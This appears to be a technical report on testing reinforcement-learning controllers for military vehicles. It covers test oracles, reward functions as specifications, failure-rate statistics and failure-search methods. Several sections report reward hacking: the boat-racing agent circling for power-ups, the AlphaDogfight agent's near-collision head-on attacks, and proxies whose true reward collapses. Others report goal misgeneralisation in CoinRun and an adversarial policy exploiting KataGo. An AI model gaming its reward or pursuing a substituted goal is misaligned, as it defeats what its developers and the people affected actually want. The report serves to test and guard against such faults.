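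An RL policy has an advantage over a clone because it practises in the states its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues extends to offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, but not to an agent that keeps interacting with its environment. However, this protection depends on the quality of the simulator. If the ground is softer than any in training or a sensor is jammed, an RL-controlled vehicle can also reach states its training did not prepare it for, and its errors can then compound. Testers have to run either kind of policy in the loop, because an error rate per decision is not enough to judge how it will perform over a mission.

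### Which difficulties belong to RL

Four features of a learned controller make it hard to test: it operates in a closed loop, it learned from a reward, its data came from exploration or simulation, and it may keep learning after deployment. A controller can have any of these without the others, so not all of the difficulty comes from RL.

Every controller operates in a closed loop, including a thermostat, a hand-written autopilot and a cloned steering policy. The cloned policy is trained by supervised learning, the area on which the operational testing manual focuses, and its errors can compound even though its developers never used a reward. A programme that relied only on the manual's model metrics would miss compounding errors, but the manual also requires closed-loop testing of the model inside the whole system.

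Training by reward is the only feature unique to RL. Testers can check whether a policy cloned from an expert did what the expert would have done. With a hand-written controller, engineers can compare the code with a control law that somebody wrote down and reasoned about. An RL policy has neither an expert nor a control law to compare it with, so testers need another standard of good driving. They could use the reward, but it may be wrong.

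RL typically uses data from exploration or simulation, but SL can too. In DAgger, a form of SL, the learner helps to generate its own data, and developers also train image classifiers on synthetic pictures. Offline RL involves no exploration during training. Whatever the training method, a tester should ask whether the data resemble the conditions in the field.

Learning after deployment is optional in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL). For systems that keep learning, the Department of Defense advises testers to check worst-case as well as average performance at every retest. Continued learning may be more dangerous with RL, because an agent that explores in the field is controlling a real vehicle while it tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

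A programme that replaced its RL controller with one cloned from an expert could therefore compare the controller's behaviour with the expert's, but it would still have to deal with compounding errors. Freezing the RL policy instead would remove the problem of continued learning, but the programme would still lack an answer key.

### Requirements on whole runs

The most direct substitute for an answer key is to judge the run as a whole. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, the oracle has the form

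*O*(*x*, π) = *TC*(exec(*x*, π))

where exec(*x*, π) is the complete record of policy π carrying out test case *x*, and *TC* is a criterion that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. For the goods vehicle, a run might pass if the vehicle arrives with energy left, hits nothing and spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. Nobody has to say which way it should have turned at step 47.

Such an oracle passes any behaviour that its criterion does not cover. *MANGO* (2026), which concerns robots that follow written instructions, describes a test in which a robot must put a bowl in a drawer and close it. The oracle checks that the bowl is inside and the drawer is shut, but not how the arm moved, so a robot that broke a glass on the way would pass. Safety requirements often concern these intermediate steps, so a criterion for a military vehicle has to cover how the vehicle reaches its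 destination as well as whether it gets there.

Testers must also apply the criterion to each run, not to the average. The developers in Imrie and colleagues' study treated an average of 15.94 timesteps in unsafe zones as satisfying the limit of 20. But if half the runs spent no time there and the other half spent 30 timesteps, the average would be 15 and half the runs would break the limit.

A criterion can also contain mistakes. The formal requirements in Imrie and colleagues' paper assign the number 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the goal, but then swap the two. As printed, the formulas require a collision on at least 60% of missions and an arrival on no more than 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text, but the same slip in a working test program would pass vehicles that crash.

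### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs when nobody knows the correct value of either. The tester specifies how the outputs *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) must be related if the inputs *x* and *y* are related in a certain way. The Department of Defense recommends the method for machine learning and distinguishes two versions, one where the output should change in a known way when the input changes and one where it should stay the same.

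Gross and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that lands a spaceship. If the tester doubles the gravity, the agent should use more thrust. They stress that satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. An agent could use more thrust and still crash. They also warn that many relations reveal few faults because they are trivial or too loose.

A test based on a relation can also fail a good policy. For the goods vehicle, a natural relation is mirror symmetry, which means that if the tester swaps left and right in all the sensor readings, the two wheel commands should also swap. This works well unless the obstacle is dead ahead and everything else is symmetrical. The mirrored scene is then identical to the original, so a deterministic policy can satisfy the relation only by giving both wheels the same speed. It would have to stop, reverse or drive straight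 into the obstacle, and a policy that sensibly turned left would fail the test.

For this reason, it is better to treat a violation as grounds for investigation than as proof of a fault. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) takes roughly this position, stating that a violation "suggests the presence of a defect". *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) is also cautious. It expresses what people know about a task as relations between states and actions, without assuming that any particular action the agent chose was correct.

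### Comparison with an expert or a rival

A human expert can watch recorded runs and pick out behaviour that looks dangerous, including behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. This is valuable, but He and colleagues consider it too slow and too dependent on expertise to cover the range of situations an RL agent meets. An agent's disagreement with an expert is also weak evidence that the agent is wrong. RL policies have matched the best human players at chess and go, and a policy that good will sometimes be right to do what the expert would not.

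Another program can take the expert's place. The operational testing manual lists differential testing, which it defines as comparing similar implementations and treating inconsistency as a sign of faulty behaviour. This would work badly for RL if it compared individual actions, because two good policies may pass an obstacle on different sides.

He et al. therefore compare the total rewards of two agents. Their tool, Delta, first runs the agent under test from many varied starting states to look for crashes, and saves every run. It then uses offline RL to train a second agent, the challenger, on the saved runs. Finally, it starts both agents from the same states and flags each case in which the challenger earns more. Across five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, Delta flagged an average of 2,518 cases per task, and found 50.2% more than the baseline methods on average.

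Each of these cases shows that a better run was possible, which a tester could not learn from the original agent alone. But the researchers counted any improvement, however small, so many of the cases may be trivial. The method also assumes that neither the agent nor its environment behaves randomly, which is unrealistic for a vehicle driving on mud.

He and colleagues also take a challenger's failure to win as confirmation that the original agent is close to optimal. This seems too strong, because the challenger learned from the original agent's own runs and may have missed the same opportunities. The same reward function also scores both agents, so the comparison will not reveal a hazard that the function leaves out.

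## The reward function as a specification

RL training pushes a policy towards whatever earns the most reward, so the reward function acts as the specification even if nobody intended it as one. Engineers write it to stand in for what the users require, and any difference between the two can become part of what the policy learns. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of RL for military command, lists the difficulty of defining the training precisely among the problems that grow as applications broaden. For example, a reward for running a campaign well is harder to write than one for keeping a battery charged.

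### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. If *J*₁(π) is a policy's expected return under the true reward and *J*₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ for which

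*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

An agent that moved from π′ to π would raise its training score and do its job worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic can, because it scores cleaning the attic as 1 and cleaning the other two rooms as 0, although the owner would value the second result twice as much. Roughly, an omission is harmless if the omitted items together do not outweigh any single item included. Few rewards for a military vehicle could meet this condition. A reward that counts progress and collisions omits noise, damaged fences and people forced to move out of the way, which together easily outweigh a metre of progress.

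Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which return rises, and unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one return while lowering the other.

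The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and proved that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition that requires a baseline policy, such as the way people drive now. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the baseline, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the baseline on the true reward. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlated with short commutes under ordinary driving, but the policy that optimized for average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers.

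This version suits military testers better because an army can usually use the crewed truck it already owns as a baseline. But it can miss a fault, because a policy that exploits a gap in its reward and still beats the crewed truck overall would not count as hacking.

The best-known case of reward hacking is a boat-racing game in which the agent drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. The researchers built these proxies to see whether they would fail, so the result does not estimate how often engineering projects fail. The timing of the failures may matter more to a tester. In some experiments the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A controller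 that passed its tests could therefore fail them after another month of training, even though its proxy reward had improved. Detecting this requires measuring the true objective separately throughout training.

Engineers can also try to correct the reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to adjust a flawed function and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired function is not hackable according to the baseline definition. However, this guarantee applies to the optimal policy for the repaired function, and RL training often stops at a suboptimal policy.

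### Penalties and constraints

A penalty in a reward function works as a price, and the optimal policy accepts collisions whenever they cost less than avoiding them. In an invented example, a delivery earns 10 and each timestep costs 0.1, with no discounting. A narrow gap takes 20 timesteps, and the vehicle hits something there on 5% of missions. A detour takes 60 timesteps, with collisions on 1% of missions. The vehicle can also stay where it is and earn nothing. A collision prevents the delivery and costs a penalty *C*. If a failed trip uses as many timesteps as a successful one, the expected returns are:

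- gap: 0.95 × 10 − 2 − 0.05*C* = 7.5 − 0.05*C*
- detour: 0.99 × 10 − 6 − 0.01*C* = 3.9 − 0.01*C*

| Collision penalty | Return from gap | Return from detour | Return from staying put | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 0 | Gap, with collisions on 5% of missions |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0 | Detour, with collisions on 1% of missions |
| 400 | −12.5 | −0.1 | 0 | Staying put, with no deliveries |

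Suppose the requirement allows collisions on 2% of missions. With a penalty of 10, the policy that maximizes reward violates the requirement, so more training will not help. Only a penalty between 90 and 390 produces a vehicle that both delivers and meets the requirement. Engineers could calculate that range from the collision rates, but they seldom know those rates before training. Rare accidents make the problem worse. If the gap caused a collision once in 1,000 missions and the detour never did, the penalty would have to exceed 3,990 for the detour to have the higher expected reward, and the agent would experience a collision only about once in every 1,000 trips through the gap.

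A constrained Markov decision process spares engineers from guessing the price. They give the hazard its own cost function, separate from the reward, and set a limit *d* on its expected total:

maximise *J*_R(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*_R is the expected return and *J*_C is the expected cost. One common training method maximises *J*_R − λ(*J*_C − *d*), where the multiplier λ acts as the penalty. Training adjusts λ, raising it while the cost is above the limit *d* and lowering it when the cost is below.

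In the example, the cost is 1 for a collision and the limit is 0.02. The best policy under this constraint chooses randomly on each mission, taking the gap with probability 0.25 and the detour otherwise. Its average collision rate equals the limit, at 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, and its return is 4.8, against 3.9 for always taking the detour. But every mission through the gap still carries a 5% risk, two and a half times the limit, and the lower risk on other missions does not protect the people near the gap. A programme could prevent this by applying the limit to each route separately or by forbidding random choices between routes.

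Limits on accumulated exposure have the same weakness. Under Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost *X* reaches *a* is at most the average of *X* divided by *a*. If the goods vehicle spends all 500 timesteps of one mission in 25 in an unsafe zone and none in the other 24 missions, its average is 20 timesteps per mission.

Engineers can get closer to the requirement by defining the cost as 1 for any mission that exceeds 20 unsafe timesteps and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of breaking the requirement. The policy also needs a running count of unsafe timesteps among its inputs, or it cannot act differently as the count approaches 20. A 1% limit on the probability still allows one mission in 100 to fail. A limit of zero would allow no failures, but in the example only a parked vehicle meets it. Training also enforces the limit only approximately,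 and only in the simulator. Stronger protection on a particular mission requires a safeguard that acts during the mission, such as run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the policy before it breaks a safety limit.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents that remain competent in new conditions but act as if they were pursuing a different reward. This can happen when the intended goal coincides with an easier one throughout training.

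They demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward function described the task correctly, but in every training level an agent that simply headed for the right-hand end would also get the coin.

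The agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see coins would have, which might suggest that it had learned to seek coins to some extent. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found an excess of 3.63% for its own standard agent, but attributed it to the agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so passing more places where a coin might be.

More varied training helps, sometimes substantially. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that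 region was quite large.

Imrie and colleagues protected their goods vehicle against the simplest version of this fault by placing its goal at random, but other regularities could remain. If every simulated depot stood on flat ground, the policy might learn to look for flat ground, and nobody would notice until the army used a depot on a hill. Langosco and colleagues think this fault might be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a vehicle with the wrong goal may drive expertly to the wrong place, while one that gets lost will probably stop or wander.

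A tester can often distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad run with the original reward function. In reward hacking, the run scores high because the function itself is wrong, so engineers have to rewrite it. In goal misgeneralisation, the run scores low because the function is right but the policy no longer follows it in the new conditions, so engineers have to vary the training conditions.

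### The AlphaDogfight trials

The AlphaDogfight contest of August 2020 is the most public military example of a policy that pursued its score further than pilots would. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had eight teams build software to fly simulated F-16s in close-range combat. Heron Systems beat the other teams and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

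*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the account by the laboratory that ran the contest, attributes Heron's success to accurate gun attacks from ahead and quick kills at the merge, when two aircraft meet. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

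The contest's scoring helps to explain this. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it from the viewpoint of Lockheed Martin's team, which came second. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose. The damage per second was

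(3000 − *d*) / 2500

where *d* is the distance in feet. A shot from ahead scored as much as one from behind. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet, and the description mentions no penalty for a collision. Damage was greatest at 500 feet. Two jets flying at each other at 400 knots apiece cover that distance in less than 0.4 seconds.

Human pilots train under different rules. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), as amended in 2021, requires an attacker to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is head-on. The contest awarded damage only within 3,000 feet, so the rule would have forbidden every head-on shot that scored. The rules also require fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in most daytime training. They provide for head-on passes by directing each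 pilot to clear to the right, so the Center for Public Integrity slightly overstates the restriction when it says that pilots normally may not face off directly. The successor document, the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), keeps the restriction on guns.

Whether Heron's tactic was reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they only wanted an agent that won simulated fights, it was not. The rules against head-on shots are for peacetime training, and a pilot in a real war might take one. But DARPA meant the contest as a step towards aircraft that fly alongside people. For that purpose, an agent that routinely passes within 100 feet of another aircraft is worse than one that wins slightly less often, yet the contest would score it higher.

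A team's training reward could differ from the contest's score, so the score does not show what Heron's agent trained on. Lockheed Martin's agent gives more direct evidence about the effect of a reward. It switched between three policies, each with its own reward function. One function rewarded the aircraft for getting behind its opponent and penalized it for flying too close, but the penalty applied only during a pursuit from behind. The other two had no term for the direction of attack, and Pope and colleagues report that the resulting policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

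### Is the reward the natural metric?

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends the reward as the measure of an RL model's performance. Section 3.2.4.6 calls the reward function "the natural metric", on the grounds that "if a better metric were available, it would also constitute a better reward function". With its unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. The aim of any RL algorithm is to maximise its total reward.
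2. Any better metric of performance could serve as a better reward function.
3. If developers could have used a better reward function, they would have done so.
4. Therefore no available metric is better than the reward.

The first premise is true of the algorithm but not of the vehicle's buyers, who care about the reward only as a means of getting the load delivered.

The second premise is partly true. Developers can turn almost any score for a whole run into a reward by giving it only at the end. This has limits even in theory. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express every possible ranking of policies. The larger difficulties are practical, and they also undermine the third premise, because a good metric may be too sparse, too costly or too delayed to train on.

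Every team in AlphaDogfight knew how the contest would be scored, but the score was too sparse to train on. An untrained agent might never get its opponent into a two-degree cone, and so would never receive any reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds frequent smaller rewards for behaviour that experts consider useful. To choose the final agent, they counted wins minus losses against three representative opponents, a measure closer to the real aim than the shaped rewards. DeMay and colleagues trained their agents on a series of gradually harder tasks, which they say can make shaping unnecessary. They warn that shaping often encourages behaviour nobody intended.

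Expert judgement takes too much time to use as a metric for every training engagement. Lockheed Martin's training runs involved tens of thousands of engagements, each lasting up to five minutes. An instructor who watched 20,000 full-length engagements would need 1,667 hours, most of a working year, to score one run. In practice, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few recordings, and the team revised the reward functions in response. Other measures become available only long after training has ended. For example, a supply unit may not discover for six months that a policy's abrupt braking wears out gearboxes.

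The argument also overlooks that training an agent on a metric can make the metric less informative, as Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results, suggests. Suppose a vehicle's contact sensor detects nearly all hard impacts but misses most gentle ones. For a policy that has never trained on its readings, the sensor gives a reasonable indication of how often the vehicle hits things. If the developers then penalise recorded contacts, training may produce a policy that nudges obstacles slowly. Recorded contacts would then fall without any reduction in real contacts, making the sensor useless as a check. A programme that turned every good metric into a reward would have no independent metrics left for testing.

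Section 2.2.1.3 of the same guidebook makes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking a key function of developmental testing, and section 3.6.3 recommends early tests of how susceptible a design is to it. For finding faults in general, the Department of Defense suggests automated searches in which each test result determines the next test, run in a simulator accredited for the purpose. But such a search needs a definition of failure. If failure is defined only as low reward, the search will miss reward hacking, which by definition earns high reward.

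The two passages are easier to reconcile if "natural metric" means the natural way to check whether training worked. Reward is easy to record and shows whether the agent is still improving, and a low reward in unfamiliar conditions can expose goal misgeneralisation. However, the only RL metrics the guidebook lists are cumulative reward, average reward over time and discounted reward, and a mistake in the reward function affects all three. A tester should therefore also count collisions from the simulator's record of positions, and keep at least one such measure out of training.

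The guidebook's example of reward hacking is an office that rewards its workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. A manager who counted only the forms would conclude that the office was doing well.

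## How much testing supports a safety claim

Once testers have a trustworthy measure of failure, such as collisions counted from the simulator's record, they must decide how many runs are enough. The programme needs more runs to rule out rarer failures, and for serious accidents the number is usually too large to reach with physical vehicles.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a vehicle fails on a fraction *p* of its missions. If the missions are independent, the chance that it completes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be large enough that an unsafe vehicle would be unlikely to get through, and the usual standard is a 5% chance or less:

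(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The table also gives the number of runs needed if the vehicle fails once during the test, and how long one vehicle would take to complete the failure-free runs at 100 seconds per mission.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free runs |
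|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 48 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 35 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 9.5 years |

Imrie and colleagues set a limit of one collision in ten missions for their goods vehicle, and 29 missions without a collision would support a claim that it meets that limit. The standard for explosives is much stricter. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon, that the military fields systems with energetic materials after analyses put the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. Testing for such low rates directly isn't feasible, so the safety case relies on analysis as well as trials.

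In a test that allows no failures and is designed for 95% confidence, a vehicle with a failure rate at or above the permitted limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass. If developers retrain ten times, test each version afresh and every version has a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Even a vehicle that fails at a third of the permitted rate has only a 37% chance of passing, so a programme needs a policy well inside its limit before testing starts.

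### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a fixed policy, independent runs and test conditions drawn from real use.

The calculation assumes a fixed policy, so runs from before retraining no longer count unless someone can show that the new policy behaves like the old one. Without that evidence, a programme that retrains every month would need another 30,000 failure-free runs each month to keep claiming a failure rate below one in 10,000.

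Simulator runs may not be independent. If a team makes 30,000 runs on 30 simulated landscapes, and the policy's failures depend mostly on the landscape, the team has closer to 30 independent trials than 30,000. If the policy doesn't fail on any of the 30, the team can conclude only that fewer than about one in ten landscapes would cause it to fail.

The assumption about real use is the weakest in a military setting. A frozen, deterministic policy fails whenever it meets certain conditions, rather than at random, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise. The Department of Defense also warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that software does not wear out and that machine learning errors do not fit the usual failure-rate models. Sparrow and colleagues think the true mix of conditions is likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary.

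An adversary can make a policy fail far more often than it did in testing. Suppose a policy fails on one ordinary mission in a million, but an enemy has found a manoeuvre that makes it fail 90% of the time and can use it on 1% of missions. The overall failure rate is then about 0.9%, or 9,000 times the rate under ordinary conditions. Three million test runs without a failure under ordinary conditions would have given an accurate picture of those conditions but been of little use for predicting the overall rate.

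### Gaps between the test points

Because random trials are expensive, test organisations often use designed experiments. They choose a few values for each factor (such as speed, slope and light), test selected combinations, and fit a statistical model to predict performance between the tested values. This works well for an aircraft's range or a gun's accuracy, which usually change smoothly as the factors vary. Engineers generally know in advance where the change is not smooth, such as near the speed of sound.

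The Department of Defense warns that the method tends to overestimate how predictable a machine learning system is. The fitted model assumes a continuous response and estimates its possible error elsewhere from the variation at the tested points. Many neural networks are mathematically continuous, but their outputs can change so steeply that a few tested points give little information about the outputs between them. A policy that chooses from a list of actions can also switch abruptly between them, and in a closed loop a small difference at one step may grow over later steps.

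Suppose testers divide the ranges of speed, slope and light into ten equal bands each and test the middle of every combination, which takes 1,000 runs. If the vehicle fails in a single block of conditions that covers 5% of each range and could be anywhere, the grid will miss it about 85% of the time. Adding more factors makes a miss more likely and multiplies the number of runs.

Designed experiments remain useful for measuring average performance and identifying which factors affect it most. For the worst case, the Department of Defense recommends separate tests to look for failures between the points tested in the original plan. Examining how the policy works internally may also help. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that testers cannot draw conclusions about untested scenarios from a black box and need to know what drives its decisions.

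### Robustness tests of a high-speed vehicle

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) applied planned sampling to an RL policy for a simulated high-speed aerospace vehicle. The vehicle has no thrust and must make an emergency descent from 30 km to 3 km, starting at 3 km per second. Every second, the policy picks one of 11 options for the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the vehicle meets the air. The policy trained for 500,000 episodes.

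The team varied the starting conditions by Latin hypercube sampling. For 50 runs, this method divides each factor's distribution into 50 equally likely bands and draws one value from each, which avoids the clusters and gaps of random sampling. The policy succeeded every time only when the starting altitude stayed within 5% (1.5 km) of its normal value, although it tolerated speed changes of up to 20%. Training had used starting altitudes with a spread of about 5 km, so the failures apparently began well inside the training range.

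Other tests interfered with the flight itself:

- Overriding the policy's command for five seconds did no lasting harm in the first 20 seconds, but caused failures after 25 seconds.
- Random errors of up to 2 degrees in the angle of attack did not prevent a successful descent. With errors of up to 4 degrees, the team reported a failure after 1,000 runs.
- A false altitude reading lasting at least ten seconds caused a failure when it came between 20 and 40 seconds into the descent.

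These results help the engineers who design the rest of the vehicle by indicating how accurate the altitude sensor and control surfaces must be and when accuracy matters most. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army-linked RL qualification process that also uses perturbation testing.

But the samples are small for a safety claim. Fifty successes in 50 runs rule out only a failure rate above about 6%. If the failure with 4-degree errors happens once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 50 would have only a 5% chance of revealing it. Random errors partly cancel over a descent, whereas a jammed sensor or a bent control surface may push in the same direction throughout. Finding the most damaging sequence of errors requires a deliberate search.

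### Searching for failures

Safety validation can aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often failures occur. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, treats these as separate goals. A method that achieves one may reveal little about the others.

**Importance sampling** estimates how often failures occur. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Suppose a severe wheel slip happens on one mission in 1,000, and the goods vehicle crashes on 10% of missions with a slip and on no others. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000. The method has four steps:

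1. Change the simulator so that a slip happens on half of all missions.
2. Run 1,000 missions. About 500 will have a slip, and about 50 will end in a crash.
3. Give each crash a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. Here that is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
4. Add the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of missions, which gives 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate.

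In general, if *p*(τ) is the real probability of a run τ and *q*(τ) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from *N* runs is

μ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *w*(τᵢ) · 1[τᵢ fails], with *w*(τ) = *p*(τ)/*q*(τ)

The term 1[τᵢ fails] equals 1 if τᵢ fails and 0 otherwise. In the example, reaching the same precision would take about 526,000 ordinary runs.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered simulator can still produce every kind of failure, but it may be badly wrong in a single test. Suppose the vehicle also crashes on one in 10,000 missions without a slip, for a reason nobody suspected. The true rate is then about two in 10,000. The 500 missions without a slip have only a 5% chance of including such a crash, so the testers will usually report half the true rate, with no sign that they have missed a kind of crash.

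Long missions cause another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every timestep. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 timesteps multiplies to nearly 14,000, and one such run can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, address this by training a neural network to choose disturbances based on the system's current state. In one of their tests, a hand-written controller balanced a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum never fell in 200 ordinary runs, but it fell in both directions in 200 runs with learned disturbances. Across four systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from the comparison methods.

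DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar sequence, in which testers find the likely failure region, concentrate tests there and then certify the resulting failure probability. Any such certificate depends on how probable testers assume each disturbance to be, and they can only guess the probability of jamming by a future enemy.

**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely failure, and it uses RL to do so. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set a second agent against the system under test. At each timestep this agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's turn, and receives a reward:

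- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failure;
- at every earlier timestep, log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so if the bonus is large enough, the agent learns to find the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Suppose a crash can follow either from one disturbance with probability 0.001 or from three with probability 0.2 each. The product for the three is 0.008, so the agent should prefer them. Likelihood matters because a simulator can nearly always produce some crash, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment, and engineers learn little from a crash that no design could avoid.

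The agent doesn't need access to the system's internals. It can control the simulator's random number seeds, and engineers can replay a failure exactly by reusing the seeds that led to it. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two and three aircraft. They reported the near-collisions they found to the developers of ACAS X.

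They also created a differential version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards finding failures that occur in one but not the other. This would suit a retrained policy, because testers could search directly for missions that the old policy completes and the new one does not, instead of waiting for ordinary runs to reveal them.

A failure found by the search agent proves that the system can fail in the simulator, but engineers still have to check whether the real vehicle would fail too. Finding no failures proves much less, because the agent may have trained badly or settled on the wrong part of the problem. The number of failures also doesn't give a failure rate, because the agent chose conditions to cause them. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) likewise caution in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that finding failures faster can produce misleading probabilities.

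Rewarding likely disturbances is also questionable when some of them come from an enemy, who may choose an unusual move because nobody expects it. Testers could keep the likelihood term for weather and sensor noise and drop it for the enemy's actions.

**Boundary search** maps where success turns into failure. In the simplest case, a vehicle climbs a 10-degree slope and fails on a 20-degree one. The tester tries 15 degrees, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after seven tests knows the limit to within a tenth of a degree. With many factors, testers fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the chance of failure in untested conditions. They run the next test where it would be most informative, update the surrogate and repeat. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses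 such a surrogate both to find failures and to estimate their probability.

Automated boundary testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, is efficient when failures form a few large regions. But according to the Department, many machine learning systems perform unacceptably in scattered places throughout the range of conditions, not just at the edges. The slope test would miss a policy's additional failures between 4 and 5 degrees, and a surrogate can miss such failures too, by predicting success across a gap it never sampled. A mapped boundary is therefore good evidence about nearby conditions but only weak evidence that the interior is safe.

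### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

The best evidence that a strong policy can have a serious hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network to see what it would do in any position, but could not read the network's parameters.

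The first successful opponent got KataGo to end games early, but this worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

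The opponent lost to human amateurs at Go, but it had learned to exploit one weakness in one kind of player. Human experts could also learn to exploit this weakness and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

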